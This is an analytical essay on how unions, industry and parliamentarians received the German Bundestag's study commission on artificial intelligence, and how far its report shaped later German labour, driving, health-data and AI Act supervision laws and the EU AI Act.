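Schröder's green light for chatbots is justified, but his green lights for weapons and binding checks are generous. He had helped write the report, and he and Röspel compiled their selection partly so that unions could quote it when lobbying lawmakers. He therefore had a reason to read vague passages favourably. His scorecard is useful for finding language that supports the unions' demands, but a poor measure of how much the unions had won.

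Röspel, who spoke for the SPD, said the members had debated, analysed and "sometimes argued". The SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020) lists four recommendations that his group had secured. Two are for more research, on the labour market and on how people and machines interact at work, and a third is for a debate about the future of social security. The fourth, for stronger co-determination, is the only one that would directly change anyone's rights.

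### Industry and the press

Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, praised the report as a "mammoth work" and a lasting reference. He also said that calls for separate AI regulation went in completely the wrong direction. He wanted laws to be technology-neutral, and rules for high-risk uses to build on each sector's existing law and institutions. The commission's members had recommended much the same, so Berg was probably arguing mainly with people who wanted a general AI law. His clearest disagreement with the majority was about data minimisation.

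The internet industry association eco (2020) was more worried about the general direction of policy. Its chair, Oliver Süme, urged legislators not to focus only on possible risks or hold up innovation with overly strict rules in advance, warning that Germany could otherwise lose out to competitors from Asia and the United States. This would be hard to sustain as a criticism of the report, since the members had rejected blanket suspicion of AI and asked for places to test it under lighter rules.

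eco also cited a study that it had published with the consultancy Arthur D. Little. According to the study, AI could raise Germany's gross domestic product by more than 13 percent by 2025, a potential of about 488 billion euros. This assumed that companies across the country would use AI. Very few did in 2020, so the figure says more about what industry hoped for than about what lawmakers could expect within five years.

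A commentary on the report in the journal Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management raised a different concern. Its title, *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie und persönliche Freiheit?*, asks whether AI is a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom. The commission's members had already listed political manipulation, facial recognition and social sorting among the ethical challenges of AI, and they wanted legal limits on the personal data that political advertisers may use. For public safety, they asked authorities to weigh the right to security against restrictions on fundamental rights. This leaves a lot of discretion, and someone who fears a gradual loss of freedom might reasonably prefer a ban on certain uses.

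Hoffmann's broadest criticism was that none of the project groups had developed concrete measures. This is too harsh, because the government group's compulsory risk classification and the health group's plan for voluntary, revocable release of patient data are specific enough for a ministry to start drafting. Her criticism does apply to the digital tax and to many recommendations that merely ask someone to promote, examine or strengthen something. It also applies to the algorithm TÜV, a concrete institution that the SPD proposed but the members could not agree to recommend.

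## What influence did the report have on later German policy?

A government document that cites the commission is good evidence that the commission's advice had some influence. A law that only matches the advice is weaker evidence, because unions, ministries and other expert bodies often wanted the same thing. A law that departs from the advice is evidence against influence. The commission also cannot have inspired anything the government had promised before it was set up.

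### The government's first answer

In March 2020 the Greens asked the government 25 questions about the first three project groups' recommendations. Christmann and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, the government had never taken up the advice of the earlier study commission on the internet. They thought this partly explained years of standstill in digital policy.

The research ministry replied for the government on 9 April, addressing all 25 questions together. It said that the government does not base its actions on preliminary reports or assess them publicly, because this would pre-empt the final report, the Bundestag's debate and the coming update of the AI strategy. It added that all available reports from relevant bodies would feed into that update. The ministry did not respond to the complaint about the earlier commission.

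This was reasonable as a matter of procedure, but it makes the commission's influence harder to measure. One of the questions was which government projects were already carrying out the recommendations before the groups published them. A list of these projects would have shown which later measures were new.

### The plenary debate

The Bundestag debated the final report for an hour on 5 November 2020. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), the official record, Daniela Kolbe urged the members responsible for each policy field to read the 800-page report. She expected the Bundestag to implement it quickly. Mario Brandenburg of the FDP counted more than 230 proposals and told the coalition that it was now up to them to act.

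The parliamentary groups praised the report but had different plans for it. Peter Felser said that the AfD had voted for it, though he called it the lowest common denominator and wanted Europe to build its own hardware, software and networks. Nadine Schön of the CDU/CSU defended her group's dissenting opinions. She wanted data policy to shift from minimising data to handling it with "care", and she opposed regulation based on finely graded risk classes. She also promised to treat the report as a resource for future policy, which commits her group to very little because it can choose the proposals it already supported from more than 230.

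Schön suggested that the commission had also affected public opinion. She cited a survey in which two out of three people in Germany wanted to use the opportunities of AI, whereas about half had been optimistic two years earlier. She admitted that it would be presumptuous to credit the commission alone, and the survey does not show how much the commission contributed.

### The updated AI strategy

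The cabinet adopted the updated strategy on 2 December 2020, less than four weeks after the debate. The strategy is the clearest example of a government document citing the commission. Bundesregierung (2020) lists the final report among the main developments since 2018. In a separate box on the commission, the government promises to take up "relevant impulses" from its work in all fields of action.

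The citation is friendly but very general, however, and does not list any measures based on the study commission's recommendations. The government describes the update as the result of seven expert forums on subjects such as research, mobility and health. In the chapter on training and recruiting AI specialists, it does not trace any measure to the study commission. By contrast, it says that a bill on competition law implements several recommendations of another advisory body, the Commission on Competition Law 4.0.

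Some of the measures match the commission's advice. For example, the government wanted to support AI modules in training for the health and care professions, as the commission's health group had recommended a year earlier. But one of the seven forums dealt with health and care, so the idea could have come from that forum. The biggest financial commitment, an increase in AI funding up to 2025 from three to five billion euros, came from the coalition's stimulus package of June 2020, before the commission had finished.

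Bitkom (2020) criticised the update for lacking clear priorities and targets for measuring its success. This lack also complicates any attempt to measure the commission's contribution to the update.

In May 2021, the government repeated to the Bundestag's research committee that it had taken the commission's recommendations into account in the update, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2021). The Greens said that only 137 million euros had been paid out in 2020, and that at this pace it would take 35 years to spend the five billion. The government replied that projects usually draw only about 10 percent of their total funding in the first year.

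### A motion in the commission's own words

The committee was discussing an FDP motion with 18 demands, several of which closely follow the project groups' recommendations as Christmann and her colleagues had quoted them a year before. The demand on competition law, almost identical to the business group's text, calls for more practical control over one's own data, clear rules of conduct for dominant platforms and more legal certainty for companies that cooperate. For regulatory sandboxes, the motion uses the business group's examples of a particular hospital and a motorway. The motion's first signatory, Brandenburg, had sat on the commission.

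The commission's report clearly influenced the FDP's motion, since the wording they share is long enough to be almost as good evidence as a citation. But the motion did not become policy. Every other group on the committee voted against it, although most of them had supported the report. The SPD said that the government was already meeting a number of the demands. The Greens said that the motion lacked a European initiative, and they objected to separate German regulation.

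### Three German laws

The Works Council Modernisation Act of June 2021 comes closest to the commission's advice. A works council that wants to consult an outside expert normally has to show that it needs one. The amended section 80(3) of the Works Constitution Act treats the expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays for the expert. Section 90 also requires employers to inform the council in good time if they plan to use AI in work processes. Section 95 extends the council's rights over selection guidelines, such as those for hiring, to guidelines that an AI system helps to draw up.

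This part of the law matches well with the commission's request for easy access to experts at the employer's or the public's expense. The general approach also fits the view of the project group on work, which had argued in the Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz's *Zusammenfassung der vorläufigen Ergebnisse* (2020) that AI develops too fast and has too many uses for detailed legislation. The group wanted lawmakers to concentrate on basic conditions and enable others to work out the rules.

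The commission had recommended that works councils have the right to initiate and co-decide training measures, but lawmakers stopped well short of this. Under the new section 96(1a), the employer or the works council can call in a conciliation board if they disagree about training, but the board can only mediate. The CDU/CSU and SPD had already promised mediation without a duty to agree in their coalition agreement of early 2018, before the Bundestag set up the commission, so the provision is not evidence of the commission's influence. The law also does not give works councils co-determination throughout an AI system's life, which was the most ambitious part of the proposal.

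The Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 matches the mobility group's advice fairly well. It allows driverless vehicles in regular traffic, within operating areas that the responsible state authority has approved. A technical supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre. The bill's official explanation lists shuttle services and hub-to-hub trips as possible uses, similar to the regular services the mobility group had proposed. Lawmakers also kept the vehicle keeper's existing liability and added compulsory insurance for the technical supervisor, in line with the group's advice to check existing rules before writing new ones.

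The coalition had already promised a law on fully autonomous vehicles in 2018. A separate ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry had proposed the act's best-known ethical rule in 2017. Under this rule, if an accident is unavoidable, the vehicle must give priority to human life and may not weigh people against each other by personal characteristics. The study commission may have strengthened support for the law, but it did not start the project.

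The Health Data Use Act of March 2024 departs from the commission's advice on the central question of consent. The commission's health group had wanted patients to release their records voluntarily. The Patient Data Protection Act of 2020 similarly let people with statutory health insurance choose, from 2023, to donate data from their electronic patient records. Under the 2024 law, pseudonymised data from these records go to a national research data centre unless the insured person objects.

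The commission wanted patients' data shared only if they chose to release it, but the 2024 law reverses this by sharing the data unless they refuse. The difference matters because most people probably never change a default. A serious argument for the change is that it gives researchers a larger and less selective data set, since people who volunteer their data may differ from those who do not. The SPD, the Greens and the FDP passed the law together, and all three had voted for the commission's report.

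Other parts of the act are closer to the commission's advice. The act eases the problem of differing state data protection laws by letting a single authority take the lead when a health research project involves several states. It also gives hospitals and doctors' practices a nationwide legal basis for using their own patients' data in research. The trust centre that pseudonymises the data also resembles the commission's proposal, but the Bundestag had already provided for one in a law of November 2019, a month before the health group published its recommendations.

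### The AI Act

Because the AI Act is an EU law, the study commission could influence it only indirectly, mainly through Germany's position in the negotiations. In September 2020, *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (2020), a motion by the governing CDU/CSU and SPD parliamentary groups on the European Commission's White Paper, called for a review of whether two risk levels were enough. The review was to consider the recommendations of the Data Ethics Commission and the study commission. The study commission had not yet published its final report, so the motion shows that the coalition groups intended to use its advice, but not that the advice had any effect.

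The Data Ethics Commission is more likely than the study commission to have influenced the risk classes. The European Commission described the Data Ethics Commission's five-level scheme in its White Paper of February 2020, eight months before the study commission reported.

The AI Act goes further than the study commission's members could agree on. It bans some practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, requires disclosure in cases such as chatbots and deep fakes, and places few requirements on most other systems. High-risk systems include safety components in products such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on social benefits. The members had disagreed about a general classification and wanted lawmakers to add requirements sector by sector, but the EU wrote one law for all sectors.

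The AI Act still has much in common with the report. It assigns most risks by use, as the commission's members had wanted, and several of its rules resemble particular recommendations. It bans employers from using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the commission's group on work had opposed the use of data that people cannot deliberately control. Public authorities must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use most types of high-risk system on the Act's list. The group on government had wanted a risk classification for every learning system that the state uses, which goes further. No citation links these rules to the report, and a regulation that 27 countries negotiated had many possible sources.

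The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models have no real counterpart in the commission's advice. Such a model, for example the one behind a chatbot, can write a school essay or a computer program. The commission had tied its requirements to particular uses, which does not work well for a developer who cannot know whether a bank or a hospital will use the model. The Act therefore requires the developers themselves to document their models, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

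Supervision of these models is also more centralised than German politicians had wanted. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them, as Tabea Rößner, chair of the Bundestag's digital committee, explained at a hearing (Deutscher Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). In their 2020 motion, the CDU/CSU and SPD had been sceptical of a central European supervisor and preferred closer cooperation between existing authorities.

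### Who supervises AI in Germany?

Germany needs its own law to name the authorities that enforce the rest of the AI Act. The Bundestag first debated the government's bill on 20 March 2026, and the digital committee recommended an amended version on 10 June. *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026) sets out the amendments.

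Under the bill, the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy networks, would become the main market surveillance authority and run the central complaints office. Other authorities would remain responsible for their own fields. BaFin, the financial regulator, and other financial supervisors would each supervise AI directly connected with the regulated services of the institutions they oversee. The states would also have their own responsibilities. A competence centre at the Network Agency would help the other authorities with complex cases, and the committee added a joint federal-state body to coordinate them.

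This arrangement is close to the study commission's preference for leaving supervision to authorities that know the sector. It also covers software that employers in every sector can use, such as recruitment tools, because the Network Agency supervises AI that the sector authorities do not. But the AI Act limited German lawmakers' choices, since it normally assigns AI in regulated products to the authorities that already monitor those products, and AI in financial services to financial supervisors. The match is therefore poor evidence that the commission influenced the bill.

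At the 2024 hearing, Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startups Association warned that splitting supervision between many authorities could lengthen procedures and make decisions unclear. Lina Ehrig of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations wanted one authority to handle each complaint from start to finish, and called for an independent advisory council on AI. The coalition's resolution on the bill keeps the "one-stop shop" as a goal. It does not create a council, but the digital committee plans to consult outside experts twice a year. The committee also wants the government to evaluate the supervisory structure within 18 months and again within three years of the law taking effect.

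The Greens thought the bill was late and the supervision too weak, according to a second report of the same date, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). They wanted more resources, clearer responsibilities and a compulsory public record of where the authorities use AI and for what purpose. This last demand resembles the government group's call for transparency about the state's systems. The committee rejected the Greens' motion but added a register to the bill, which would cover only high-risk AI in critical infrastructure and would be closed to the public.

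The CDU/CSU and SPD voted for the bill in committee, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained. Both reports predate the final plenary vote, so they do not show whether the law was in force at the end of 2026.

### Later references to the commission

Members of parliament still referred to the commission in 2021. In the May committee meeting, the SPD welcomed the growing attention to points the commission had debated at length, such as AI for the climate and the common good. The Greens recalled its advice to strengthen the role of women in AI education and asked how a new university programme would reflect this. In its most relevant answer, the government said the research ministry had funded 45 AI professorships that universities had since filled, 25 of them with women, but it did not connect this result to the commission.

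Three years later, the same committee debated German AI policy, but its report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Bildung, Forschung und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2024), does not mention the commission. The commission had not been forgotten, since two of the committee's rapporteurs, Anna Christmann and Petra Sitte, were former members. But the debate was about computing power for large AI models, and several speakers judged Germany's progress by a recent report from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The commission's report was of limited use for discussing computing power or judging progress. The digital committee's report of June 2026 on the Greens' motion, which the Bundestag had first debated in November 2025, does not mention the commission either.

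The 2021 coalition agreement between the SPD, the Greens and the FDP supported a risk-based AI Act and opposed advance regulation that would hold back innovation. The study commission's majority had taken a similar view, but the agreement's passage on the AI Act does not mention the commission. In professional literature, *Ist die künstliche Intelligenz ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie und persönliche Freiheit?* responded directly to the final report. This shows that specialists noticed the report, but not that it changed policy.

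Only one member's later post has a documented connection with the commission's work. In the plenary debate, Schön said that the CDU/CSU group had made Ronja Kemmer, its spokesperson on the commission, its AI commissioner. Schön presented this as a sign that the group would keep working on AI, but did not link the post to any particular recommendation.

The parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, has since set up its own study commission on AI, which held a hearing on start-ups and industry on 22 January 2026. Parliamentarians there evidently still find the format useful. The state's trade union federation, the DGB NRW, calls for "decent work by design" in its submission to that hearing, *Stellungnahme DGB Bezirk NRW*. The federal commission had used the same phrase in its report, but the submission cites the German Trade Union Confederation's own 2020 concept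 paper for the idea and does not credit the commission.
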